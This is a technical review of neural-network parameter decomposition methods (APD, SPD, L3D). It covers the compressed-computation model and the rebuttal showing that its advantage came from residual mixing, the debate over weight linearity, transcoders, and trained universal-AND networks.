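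As predicted, SPD split the copying layer into 2 subcomponents in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one, the fewest rank-one matrices that can add up to that layer. The network needs nearly all of them on every input that has an active feature, so they form a single mechanism. The individual subcomponents have no meaning of their own, because many other sets of 2 or 10 rank-one matrices would add up to the same layer. APD did not find the right components in these models.

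### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) introduced L3D, which came between the other two methods. L3D searches for directions in which to change the weights, rather than dividing the weights themselves. Each direction, called a subnetwork, should affect the output on some inputs and have little effect on the rest.

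For each input x, L3D takes the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference. It then computes the gradient of the distance between the two outputs with respect to all the weights. Weights that play no part in processing x have a gradient of zero, so the gradient reveals which parts of the network are in use. L3D learns two matrices that compress and rebuild these gradients. If G is the gradient for one input, then

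s = V_in · G

Ĝ = V_out · top-k(s)

loss = ‖G − Ĝ‖ / ‖G‖

The numbers in s measure how strongly each subnetwork contributes to the gradient. The top-k step keeps those with the largest absolute values across a batch and sets the rest to zero. Each column of V_out is one subnetwork, which L3D stores in a low-rank form to save memory.

L3D's subnetworks don't have to add up to the original weights. L3D scales each one to length 1, so they have no natural size, and they may point in the opposite direction to the weights they represent. L3D can therefore show how to strengthen or weaken a computation, but not whether the subnetworks account for the whole network.

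On the toy model with 5 features in 2 dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork for each feature, with storage directions nearly parallel to the original ones. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the output for its feature, and a large enough move switched that feature off completely.

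Chrisman and colleagues point out that this model is an easy case, because each weight belongs to only one feature. Although the features share neurons, splitting W into columns separates them completely. They therefore trained a network of the same form, with 10 inputs and 5 hidden neurons, to output weighted sums of its inputs. Each output mixes all the inputs, so several inputs must share the weights leading to it. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, with an error of only 6.4%. The mixing coefficients calculated from the subnetworks agreed well with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

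Another network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and all the inputs in a group were active together. L3D could use eight subnetworks, but it assigned one to each group and left two unused, so it found the groups without being given their number. Subnetworks of rank 1 rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as those of rank 5, although each group had five inputs, so the method does not reliably identify a mechanism's rank.

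The hardest toy network computed the squares of five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons each. Five subnetworks again matched the five inputs, but the error rose to 32%. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that much of it came from keeping only the largest 10% of the numbers in s, as they did in all experiments. With five subnetworks, this left an average of only 0.5 in use for each set of inputs. The error fell when they allowed more subnetworks, but this also raised the average number in use, to 1.5 with fifteen subnetworks, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

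The researchers also tried L3D on parts of two larger networks, with 100 subnetworks each. The error was 40% for one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, and many of the subnetworks matched recognizable patterns, such as continuing "Once upon" with "a". The error was 23% for one block of an image classifier, but 40% of the subnetworks were never active and many of the others were hard to interpret. These were preliminary trials with little tuning, and the researchers judged each subnetwork by looking at the inputs it affected most.

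None of L3D's toy networks had to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. The hidden layers are linear in all of them except the one that computes squares, which has ten neurons per layer for five functions. The toy model of superposition, used to test APD and SPD, has the same limitation. Braun and colleagues built the compressed-computation model, which has 50 neurons for 100 functions, to test whether APD could separate computations that share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues reused it to test SPD.

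## The compressed-computation test and why it failed, 2025 and 2026

Both APD and SPD split the input weights of the compressed-computation model into about one part per function. The model's low error, which had suggested that the functions shared neurons, came from a side effect of the model's design. Without that side effect, the network does no better than one that computes the functions for only half of its inputs.

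### The network and the score to beat

Braun and colleagues' network has 100 inputs. Each is nonzero 1% of the time, and then takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix, called the embedding, gives each input its own vector of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The network scales each vector by its input's value and adds them together. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes this sum as input, and a residual connection adds the layer's output to the sum. The transpose of the embedding then converts the total into 100 outputs.

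The correct output for input xᵢ is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The residual connection carries xᵢ to the output, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(xᵢ).

The obvious solution gives 50 inputs one neuron each and ignores the other 50. An active input is positive half the time, and the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the average squared error for an ignored input is 1/6 when it is active. The other 50 inputs have no error, which brings the average across all 100 to 1/12, or about 0.0833, per active input. Bhagat and colleagues, who later re-examined the model, call this the naive loss. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06.

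The network also treated all inputs nearly alike. When one input was 1, the corresponding output was about 1.6 instead of 2, so the neurons supplied about 0.6 of the 1 they needed to add. Several neurons contributed to each output. If a neuron can serve only one function, no network with 50 neurons should beat the naive loss, so a lower loss looked like evidence that the functions were sharing neurons.

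Computation in superposition should depend on sparse inputs. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network's solution depended on sparsity less than expected, but their experiments did not settle the question, so they called it "compressed computation" instead. They also built a version with two layers of 25 neurons to test whether APD could find a computation that spans more than one layer.

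### What APD and SPD found

Bushnaq and colleagues later added a version with three layers of 17 neurons and 102 inputs. The table shows what each method returned. "Input weights" connect the 1,000-dimensional vector to the neurons, and "output weights" connect the neurons back to the vector.

| Network | Method | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | APD | About one component per input | Split among the same components |
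| One layer | SPD | 100 subcomponents, one per input | 50 subcomponents, used together |
| Two layers | APD | Mostly one component per input, some covering two | Split among the same components |
| Two layers | SPD | 100 parts, each extending over both layers | One block of rank 50 across both layers |
| Three layers | SPD | 102 parts, each extending over all layers | One block of rank 51 across all layers |

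APD started with 130 components for the one-layer network, because some always stop being used during training. For each input, one component used the same neurons as the original network, though with somewhat smaller weights. To test whether the components were specialized, Braun and colleagues set a single input to 1 and removed a random half of the components, repeating this 10,000 times. The output barely changed as long as the component for that input remained. On ordinary inputs, removing the relevant components raised the error sharply. Removing others sometimes did too, because some components also contained part of a second input's computation.

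The two-layer network produced more of these mixed components. Restricting every component to rank one in each layer almost eliminated them, because a component could no longer hold two complete computations.

Bushnaq and colleagues split the input weights more cleanly with SPD, whose subcomponents matched the original weights closely, with less shrinkage and without the mixing. In the one-layer test, SPD had only 100 subcomponents available per matrix, so it could not have returned more. The deeper networks are better evidence for the number of subcomponents, because SPD had 400 or 500 available and still found one per input. However, those results varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer network the recovered contributions were slightly too large, which the researchers could not explain.

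APD and SPD disagreed about the output weights. APD split them up by input. SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which were needed even when only one input was active, so Bushnaq and colleagues treated them as a single component of rank 50. They had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, but concluded that APD's was wrong, probably because k, the average number of components allowed per input, was badly chosen.

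SPD's decomposition also depended on the coefficient of its importance loss. If the coefficient was too low, one input needed many subcomponents of the input weights. If it was too high, SPD divided the output weights into roughly one subcomponent per input, much as APD had done. The causal importances then fell well below 1 and the reconstruction became poor, which is a reason to prefer leaving the output weights undivided.

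### How the residual connection changed the task

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues found that the neurons had a second, unintended task. They first posted the analysis in June 2025, the same month SPD appeared. One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, had also worked on APD.

Let E be the embedding, a matrix with 1,000 rows and one column per input. The network's output is

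ŷ = Eᵀ(Ex + W_out ReLU(W_in Ex))

Multiplying out the brackets gives

ŷ = EᵀEx + D·ReLU(Cx), where C = W_in E and D = EᵀW_out

The first term is what the residual connection delivers. It should be x, but it would be exactly x only if the columns of E were perpendicular, and random directions overlap a little. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the error is

x + ReLU(x) − EᵀEx − D·ReLU(Cx) = [ReLU(x) + Mx] − D·ReLU(Cx)

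with M = I − EᵀE, where I is the identity matrix. Training the original network is therefore equivalent to training a plain network with one hidden layer, and no residual connection, to output

ReLU(x) + Mx

Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix because it mixes the other inputs into each output's target. Its diagonal is zero because every column of E has length 1. Each other entry is the negative of the overlap between two directions, and in 1,000 dimensions its typical size is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

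These entries are small, but there are many of them. If one input is 1, the residual connection leaks about 0.03 into each of the other 99 outputs. The squares of these leaks add up to about 0.1, compared with a squared error of 1 from the missing ReLU. The neurons can reduce the loss by cancelling some of this leakage without computing ReLUs.

Braun and colleagues knew that the embedding added noise. They checked the outputs for inactive inputs, found that most of the noise there came from the neurons, and chose 1,000 dimensions partly to keep the embedding's share small. They did not consider that the neurons' noise might be a response to the embedding's noise.

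### Why 50 neurons cannot win without the mixing

The original inference could not have worked. Without the mixing, the network's 100 outputs are D times a list of 50 numbers, so they always lie in the same 50-dimensional subspace, whatever the neurons compute. The 100 targets vary almost independently and by equal amounts, so no 50-dimensional subspace can contain much more than half of their total squared size.

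For inputs that are active with probability p, the average of ReLU(xᵢ)² is p/6, and the average of ReLU(xᵢ)·ReLU(xⱼ) for two different inputs is p²/16. The table of these averages has 99 equal eigenvalues of p/6 − p²/16 and one larger one. Outputs in 50 dimensions must miss at least the 50 smallest, which makes the loss per active input at least

1/12 − p/32

At p = 0.01 this is 0.0830, compared with a naive loss of 0.0833. So on the task without mixing, no set of weights can beat the naive network by more than about 0.4%.

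The same calculation shows that squared error hardly distinguishes a network that shares neurons between inputs from one that doesn't. Suppose each neuron serves two inputs and sends half its value to each of the two corresponding outputs. If one input is 1, its own output is too low by 1/2 and its partner's is too high by 1/2, for a total squared error of 1/2. The naive network has a squared error of 0 on half of its inputs and 1 on the other half, so its average is also 1/2. This is why researchers who wanted the model to share neurons later retrained it with a different loss.

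Mixing changes the result because it makes the target larger along some directions than others. About half of M's eigenvalues are positive and half are negative. The mixing term adds to the ReLU term along directions with positive eigenvalues and partly cancels it along the others. Outputs confined to the 50 directions where the target is larger can then capture more than half of it.

We can estimate the benefit for inputs with one active feature. Assume that M is symmetric and random with entries of typical size σ, and that all encoder weights are positive, so that the neurons respond only to positive inputs. If the network reproduces the 50 largest directions perfectly, its loss is about

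(1/6)(0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)

At σ = 0 this is the naive loss. It falls to a minimum of about 0.063 at σ = 0.028, then rises because the network cannot correct the leakage from negative inputs. The estimate is rough, since positive encoder weights can't pick out any 50 directions exactly, while a few negative weights would help with negative inputs. But it is close to the trained network's loss of about 0.06. It also fits Braun and colleagues' remark that smaller embeddings made the network worse. A 1,000-dimensional embedding has σ = 0.032, close to the optimum, while a 100-dimensional one has σ = 0.1, far above it.

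### The controls

Bhagat and colleagues tested their explanation by training the simplified network with different mixing matrices. The network reproduced the original results with the matrix that the embedding produces. A random symmetric matrix gave almost exactly the same loss, and a random asymmetric matrix gave a similar pattern. The network did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs when the mixing matrix M was set to zero.

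The researchers tested whether mixing merely helps training find a good solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on targets without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to the naive level. The limit on outputs from 50 neurons explains why, since without mixing no solution has a lower loss than the naive one.

They then varied the typical size of the entries in M from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell steadily until the size reached about 0.03, then rose. If the advantage came from computing ReLUs, it should not grow as an unrelated term in the target gets larger.

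The trained weights also reflect the mixing matrix. The neurons read from and write to directions that lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by M's eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. When the researchers passed each eigenvector through the encoder and decoder without the ReLU, about the first 50 kept their direction, with a sharp drop after that. The entries of the product DC, which describes how each input influences each output when every ReLU is active, were strongly correlated with the entries of M. DC's diagonal entries were higher by a constant amount, presumably to produce the intended ReLUs.

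These results are for networks trained on sparse inputs, with p up to about 0.05. When p was above about 0.2, the trained networks instead gave about half of the inputs a neuron each. They barely responded to the other half but added a constant offset to the corresponding outputs, which makes sense when inputs are often active. A hand-built network of this kind matched or beat the trained ones. Its small advantage over the naive network is consistent with the limit of 1/12 − p/32, which leaves more room for improvement as p grows.

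These two solutions may also explain why Braun and colleagues saw so little dependence on sparsity. They tested each network only at the sparsity used to train it, so their comparison mixed two kinds of network, each suited to the inputs it was trained on. When Bhagat and colleagues tested the networks at other sparsities, those trained on sparse inputs did worse on dense inputs.

### What the rebuttal leaves open

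Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs, without error bars. This hardly affects the main conclusion, because the result at M = 0 follows from the number of neurons and the squared-error loss. The lack of repeated runs matters more for the exact value of the best mixing size and for how consistently training finds the solution described.

The naive loss of 0.0833 is also not a fair baseline for the original network, because it applies to targets without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues say that they did not adjust it. If a network handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the mixing, its loss would also include the average squared leakage of about 0.033, for a total of about 0.116. The trained network therefore beats such a network by more than it first appeared to, but it can do so only by fitting the mixing term.

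There is also no complete account of how the trained network works. The researchers noticed that its encoder weights were mostly positive, so they tried to build a similar network directly from M. They used semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates a matrix as a product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries, and took the nonnegative factor as the encoder. The resulting network beat the naive loss over a range of mixing sizes, with a similar rise and fall, but its loss never got as low as the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse. The mixing matrix therefore explains the source of the advantage, but not every detail of the weights.

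### What the decompositions still show

The rebuttal doesn't invalidate SPD's split of the input weights. Braun, Bushnaq and their colleagues judged the split mainly by comparing its parts with the network's own weights, and that comparison doesn't depend on what the network computes. The trained network spreads each input over several neurons, and SPD found 100 parts in a matrix of rank 50, each needed for only one input.

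But this test was easier than it seemed. The 100 inputs arrive along nearly perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions, so they are not in superposition when they reach the neurons. Each part of the input weights can therefore respond to one input and only weakly to the rest. SPD had already found this same split into columns in the toy model of superposition. Almost any network that reads sparse inputs this way should allow it, whatever the network computes. The deeper versions don't change this much, because the residual connection carries the original inputs to every layer.

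Bushnaq and colleagues' description of the parts also needs correcting. They wrote that each part of the input weights helps compute x + ReLU(x) for one input. Since the product DC resembles the mixing matrix, each part must also help cancel its input's leakage into the other 99 outputs. A method can therefore recover a part accurately even if researchers are wrong about what it does.

The output weights were the harder test because only they take the shared neurons' activity as input. The 100 inputs produce 100 patterns of activity in just 50 neurons. A part of the output weights that served only one input would have to output nearly zero for the other 99 patterns, which is generally impossible in 50 dimensions. In the toy model of superposition, a ReLU at the output removes much of this kind of interference, but no ReLU follows the output weights here.

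One linear map may therefore decode all the patterns together, which would make SPD's undivided block correct. Alternatively, SPD may be unable to separate computations where they overlap. Nobody has worked out this network's full mechanism, so there is no independent way to tell which explanation is true.

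## Whether the weights of separate mechanisms add up: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

APD and SPD can succeed only if the weights of a network's separate mechanisms add up to the weights of the whole network, an assumption called weight linearity. It holds by design in the hand-built networks that combine many circuits, but when the dispute began, nobody had a trained network known to compute this way. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both the APD paper and the critique of the compressed-computation model, questioned the assumption. Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of APD and SPD, defended it. They agree on more than this suggests, and part of the dispute is about what to call a mechanism.

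### What has to add up

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights. Weight linearity requires a list of the same length for each mechanism, so that

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

and each θ_c is enough on its own to carry out its mechanism. Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in this form because training writes all of them into the same list of weights. The full list does everything the network does and a list of zeros does nothing, so they expect each mechanism to lie somewhere in between.

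It means little that the parts add up to the original weights unless they also meet the condition behind SPD's random masks, which is that removing any share of the unneeded parts leaves the output about the same. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that this condition also lets researchers combine explanations. If one input needs the parts in a set S₁ and another needs those in S₂, a network made of both sets should handle both inputs. Researchers could then build an account of the whole network from explanations of single inputs.

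If the correct parts don't sum to the network's weights, the faithfulness loss in APD and SPD pushes training away from them, so the decomposition will contain distorted or merged parts, or extra parts that only make up the difference.

### Three features in a plane

Heimersheim's example has three feature directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

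The network applies the matrix 5I to them, which multiplies every vector by 5. An obvious part for feature i is the rank-one matrix 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, which reads along vᵢ and writes five times the result along vᵢ. On its own, this part turns vᵢ into 5vᵢ, as it should. But the three parts together give

5v₁v₁ᵀ + 5v₂v₂ᵀ + 5v₃v₃ᵀ = 7.5I

The excess comes from the overlap between the directions. When only feature 1 is active, the parts for features 2 and 3 each read −1/2, so they write −2.5v₂ and −2.5v₃. Since v₂ + v₃ = −v₁, this adds 2.5v₁ to the correct 5v₁. Shrinking every part by a third corrects the sum, but then each part alone gives only 3.3vᵢ.

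Heimersheim could not find a better split because no linear part can respond to feature 1 alone. Such a part would have to output zero for v₂ and v₃, but v₁ = −(v₂ + v₃), so it would also output zero for v₁. Three separate parts could work only if a later step, such as a ReLU, removed the unwanted responses.

By APD's criteria the matrix is a single component, and Heimersheim agrees. SPD likewise treated the copying layer in the toy model of superposition as one mechanism. The example shows that a matrix can act on many features without having a separate part for each, but it doesn't refute the methods.

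### Neurons and weights that serve several functions

Heimersheim's other argument is that a ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) passes on any positive value of x₁ when x₂ is 1. If we remove the weight for x₂, x₁ has no effect until it exceeds 1. Heimersheim's intuition is that a network's weights would have to be quite special for functions that share neurons to work independently.

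The shift does no harm if x₂ is 0, since its weight then has no effect, or if the function needs both inputs, since both weights then belong to parts that must stay. The harm comes from interference. Suppose 400 unneeded parts each add or subtract 0.02 at random from a neuron's input. Their total is typically about 0.4 in size, so removing them all moves the threshold by that much. If the interference has a nonzero average, training may also have adjusted the neuron's bias to offset it. APD and SPD leave the biases in place, so this adjustment would remain after the interference is removed.

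Commenters on the SPD paper objected that if several computations use the same weights, those weights should count once for each of them. The parts would then sum to more than the network's weights. Suppose mechanisms A, B and C each need one weight of their own and a fourth weight that they share, all equal to 1:

θ_A = (1, 0, 0, 1), θ_B = (0, 1, 0, 1), θ_C = (0, 0, 1, 1)

These add up to (1, 1, 1, 3), but the network's weights are (1, 1, 1, 1). We can restore the sum by making the shared weight a separate part. This gives four parts, and each mechanism uses two of them, so the parts no longer correspond to A, B and C.

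The universal AND layer has the same property on a larger scale. In the example with 100 inputs and 400 neurons, each neuron is connected to about 20 inputs, so the weight from one input to a neuron is used in about 19 ANDs. If every AND had its own copy of the weights it uses, the total would be about 19 times too large. But if we split the weights so that each part contains one input's connections, the parts add up exactly, and a part has no effect when its input is 0. The layer therefore satisfies weight linearity if its mechanisms are the 100 inputs, but not if they are the 4,950 ANDs. Heimersheim counts this construction as evidence for weight linearity, but it supports weight linearity only for the split by input.

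Adler and Shavit's network for a chosen list of ANDs, by contrast, gives each AND its own random set of neurons when few ANDs use the same input. The weight matrix leading to those neurons is the sum of rank-one parts, one for each AND. So even among networks that compute ANDs, the design determines which parts add up to the weight matrix.

### The case for adding up

Bushnaq's main evidence is that the circuits' weights add up in the known constructions, and that he has been unable to devise a general scheme in which they don't. This shows that networks can work this way, but it is weaker evidence about what training produces, because someone who designs a network out of circuits will naturally start by adding their weights. Even the hand-coded rotation network needed a correction that belonged to no single circuit.

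He also argues that there cannot be more circuits than weights, even though a layer can store many more features than it has dimensions. If the plane had 100 million feature directions instead of three, the matrix 5I would still have only four entries, and describing 100 million separate parts would take vastly more information than the matrix contains. This argument fits Adler and Shavit's result that the size of the weights limits how many chosen functions a network can compute. It is a good reason not to expect a part for every feature, but it doesn't establish that the parts add up. The example with the shared weight has fewer mechanisms than weights, three against four, and its mechanisms still don't add up.

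Bushnaq also argues that a matrix should not be split if it applies the same linear map to everything. Suppose a network stores the time as a direction in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees then adds three hours to any time. Replacing the rotation with 24 separate rules, such as "one o'clock becomes four o'clock", would make the description longer and leave out times like half past one. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if five features in superposition pass through a rotation, the important information is five maps, each from an old direction to a new one. Bushnaq sees no point in splitting the rotation this way unless the network does something different with each feature.

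### Why an output matrix might be one map

The argument matters most for output matrices, which carry the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. SPD left the output matrix of the compressed-computation model undivided. The same commenter took this as a sign that something was wrong, because a layer that performs many computations should have a separate part for each output. Bushnaq replied that there is little reason to expect a network's output matrix to consist of separate readouts, because they add a lot of noise. He had mistakenly used separate readouts himself in the 2024 construction, until Linda Linsefors corrected it.

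The size of the noise follows from the bound on interference that Borobia and colleagues give. Suppose 100 functions share 50 neurons, and each function has a linear readout that returns 1 for its own pattern of activity. When one function is active, the squared errors of the other 99 readouts add up, on average, to at least

(100 − 50)/50 = 1

This is as large as the squared signal, and no ReLU removes it before it enters the stream. A network can instead pass on the neurons' activations with one map and make the separate readings with the next layer's input matrix, which feeds directly into a ReLU.

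This is a plausible reason for a network to use one map, but SPD's result doesn't independently confirm it. Bushnaq and colleagues say Linsefors's corrections to the theory helped them interpret this model, and the theory they said the result matched was still unpublished.

The commenter also pointed out that in a language model, the residual stream carries every layer's output directly to the final prediction, with no later ReLU on that path. If SPD can't divide the matrices that write to this path, it will reveal little about a large share of the model's weights. The commenter doubted, too, that interference is only noise, because real features occur together in regular patterns and training might arrange their overlaps to be useful. Bushnaq agreed that training will arrange the features' directions to suit the network, but not that interference between circuits can be useful in general.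 If it were, he would take this as strong evidence that superposition is the wrong description of such networks.

### A weaker requirement

A decomposition can be useful even if its parts don't add up. Heimersheim describes a weaker requirement, which he calls mechanistic faithfulness and credits to Bushnaq. Under this requirement, every intervention on the decomposition, such as removing a mechanism, must correspond to some change in the original network's weights.

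For mechanisms A, B and C, this means that seven sets of weights must exist. One is the original, θ_ABC. Three keep two mechanisms each (θ_AB, θ_AC and θ_BC), and three keep only one (θ_A, θ_B and θ_C). Weight linearity also requires these sets to be related by addition:

θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

The example with the shared weight meets the weaker requirement but not the stronger one. To remove C, we set its own weight to zero and keep the shared one, which gives θ_AB = (1, 1, 0, 1). We can remove A or B in the same way. But adding θ_C back to θ_AB counts the shared weight twice.

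The three features in the plane don't meet even the weaker requirement. If a matrix multiplies v₂ and v₃ by 5, it must also multiply v₁ by 5, so no change to its four entries can remove feature 1 alone. This is a good reason to treat the matrix as one part, and it doesn't rely on weight linearity.

The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues uses "faithful" differently, calling a decomposition parameter-faithful if its parts add up to the weights and mechanistically faithful if every set of parts that includes the needed ones produces the right output. Its method makes the sum exact by defining a leftover part for each matrix, equal to the matrix minus all the other parts. The network should never need this leftover, so removing any share of it should not harm the output.

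The leftover makes weight linearity testable. In the plane, the three parts 5vᵢvᵢᵀ leave a leftover of −2.5I. With everything switched on, the matrix is correct. If we remove only the leftover, the network multiplies its input by 7.5 instead of 5. If we keep only the leftover and the part for feature 1, v₁ becomes 2.5v₁ instead of 5v₁. Either test would expose parts that work alone but don't sum to the original matrix.

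But the test can't require perfection, because even circuits that add up exactly by design interfere slightly when inactive, and removals chosen to do harm can exploit this interference. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore consider complete robustness too strict a requirement. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be, but suggest looking at the removals that researchers would want to make. In practice, weight linearity can only hold approximately, and researchers haven't agreed on how closely it must hold.

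### The contrast with transcoders

A transcoder is a widely used tool that does without weight linearity altogether. It is a new layer, much wider than the original, that learns to reproduce the original layer's output while using few of its own units on any input. The training loss, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it, is

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

MLP(x) is the original layer's output, TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and the last term penalizes the total activation z of the transcoder's units. The original weights don't appear in this formula, so nothing in training makes the transcoder's weights add up to them.

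Heimersheim uses transcoders to show how unusual weight linearity is. In his example, 24,576 components with 768 weights each replace a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights. That is eight times as many numbers, and he expects the components to sum to a much larger matrix than the original. He warns against reading too much into the comparison, because transcoders also add new nonlinear units and don't try to preserve how the original layer computed its output. He suspects that they don't meet the weaker requirement either, because there may be no change to the original weights that has the same effect on the layer's output as removing a transcoder unit.

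Bushnaq and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that this extra freedom lets a wider layer carry out computations that the original couldn't, so researchers need some idea beforehand of what they are looking for. In parameter decomposition, by contrast, every combination of parts is a possible setting of the original weights.

Some evidence suggests that transcoders don't closely follow the layers they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models matched the original layer's Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on cosine similarity than a selection of the layer's own neurons. Transcoder units that closely resembled original neurons accounted for nearly all the match. The other units scored only about 0.1 in all but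 the last few layers. This supports the worry that matching outputs is not enough, but the measurement covers only small changes to the input and doesn't test whether the original weights split into parts that add up.

### What experiments could settle

Whether trained networks satisfy weight linearity is a factual question. A direct test needs a trained network with known functions that share neurons. For three such functions, researchers could search for the seven sets of weights that mechanistic faithfulness requires, and then compare

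θ_ABC − θ_AB with θ_AC − θ_A

Both differences are the weights we subtract to remove C, once with B present and once without it. Weight linearity requires them to be equal. Different weights can compute the same function, so the search has to look for seven sets of weights that are consistent with each other, and it may fail even if they exist. Running it on a hand-built network whose circuits add up would show how often it misses sets that exist.

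Researchers could test the argument about thresholds by removing unneeded parts in many combinations and recording how far each neuron's input moves, how often it crosses the threshold and how much the network's output changes. If Heimersheim's worry is justified, the output should change substantially, and the change should probably grow with the number of functions active at once.

For output matrices, the most useful experiment would be to run SPD, as a control, on the 2024 construction, whose output matrix is by design a sum of separate readouts and whose noise is manageable in a single layer. If SPD left that matrix undivided too, its result on the compressed-computation model would not be evidence that trained networks use one map. If SPD found the separate readouts, that result would be much stronger evidence for one map. To test whether interference is useful, researchers could randomly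 swap which feature uses which direction in a trained language model, retrain the weights that read the features, and check whether the loss stays higher than before the swap. The swap keeps the same set of overlaps but destroys any useful arrangement of them.

Other disagreements are about what counts as a mechanism, and no experiment can settle them. The clock's rotation can be counted as one mechanism or as 24 rules, and the universal AND layer can be said to have a mechanism for each input or for each AND. The weaker requirement is a sensible guide for someone who wants to edit a network, because there is little point in calling a feature a separate mechanism if no change to the weights can remove it without affecting the others. Someone who wants to know what the network represents may still want the full list of features.

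More than one decomposition can satisfy every condition discussed so far. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a small version of Gibson's construction with 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups, and the circuits in each group also sum to a rank-one matrix. Splitting the weights into either the 64 circuits or the eight groups gives the correct total, and each input needs only one part. They prefer the 64 circuits because a part that contains eight circuits has more machinery than any one input needs. To favour such splits, they had to add a penalty on parts that the network uses often.

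## Networks trained on logical and memory tasks, 2025 and 2026

Testing weight linearity directly requires trained networks whose functions share neurons, and training may not produce them. Shi and colleagues point out that the known constructions show only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them. Several small experiments have trained networks on true-or-false inputs, and in all of them single neurons ended up serving several functions, though not always because neurons were scarce.

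### Universal AND with a trained layer

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on universal AND, the task of making the AND of every pair of inputs readable from one layer. Despite the paper's title, these networks are different from the 50-neuron compressed-computation model. The standard network had 1,000 hidden neurons and 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time. Newgas also tried widths from 20 to 10,000 and up to 50 active inputs. Each input had its own axis, so the input features were not in superposition. The readout was also trained, and at a width of 1,000 it had about 10 million weights, a hundred times as many as the encoder, so the network was short of neurons but not of parameters.

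Most pairs have no active member, so Newgas weighted the loss to make pairs with two, one and no active members count equally.

The trained encoder weights were unexpectedly simple. Each neuron's weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, arranged in no discernible pattern. Typically about three quarters of the weights were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25. Every neuron therefore responds to every input, whereas each neuron in Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction responds to only a small random subset.

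For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four kinds according to their weights for those inputs. The table gives each kind's outputs when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

| Weights for the two inputs | Share of neurons | Neither active | First active | Second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
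| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the average outputs in the first and last rows, subtracting those in the middle two, and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Without the ReLU, the weights would cancel exactly and the same combination would always be 0, so the whole signal comes from the negative sums that the ReLU sets to zero.

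Other active inputs add interference. When a pair's output should be 0, this interference cancels on average, as it does in the dense random layer of Hänni and colleagues but not in their sparse layer.

The next table compares the two designs for 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. The dense layer has the weights and bias above, and the sparse layer connects each input to each neuron with probability 0.1. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

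| Pair | Correct value | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 | 1.05 ± 0.03 | 1.10 ± 0.09 |
| One active | 0 | 0 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.13 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0 ± 0.12 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

If the three kinds of pair count equally, as in Newgas's loss, the dense layer's root-mean-square error is about half the sparse layer's. If every pair counts equally, the sparse layer has the lower error, because 94% of pairs have no active member. The dense solution may therefore result partly from how Newgas weighted the loss, although trained readouts could change this comparison.

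Newgas explains the preference differently, by estimating the variance of each readout. The variance is of order k²/n for the dense layer and k/(√n log²m) for the sparse one, so the dense layer should have lower variance when k is well below √n/log²m. With n = 1,000 neurons and m = 100 inputs, this threshold is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms), while the experiment had k = 3 active inputs. But the estimate gives only growth rates, so it doesn't establish which layer has lower variance at this size.

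Newgas's other explanation is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation over many neurons. This fits the results from wide networks, where training still produced the noisy dense layer even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give every pair its own neuron and compute every AND exactly.

It is less clear how much training contributed. When Newgas froze the encoder at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. The experiment is therefore good evidence that networks will use ANDs that can already be read from a random layer, but weaker evidence that training produces a special circuit.

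The dense layer also needs sparse inputs. With about ten or more active inputs, and especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, some networks instead learned a readout of roughly 0.4(xᵢ + xⱼ), which doesn't compute the AND. Among readouts of the form a(xᵢ + xⱼ), this one has the smallest total squared error when pairs with neither, one or both inputs active count equally, since a = 0.4 minimizes a² + (2a − 1)².

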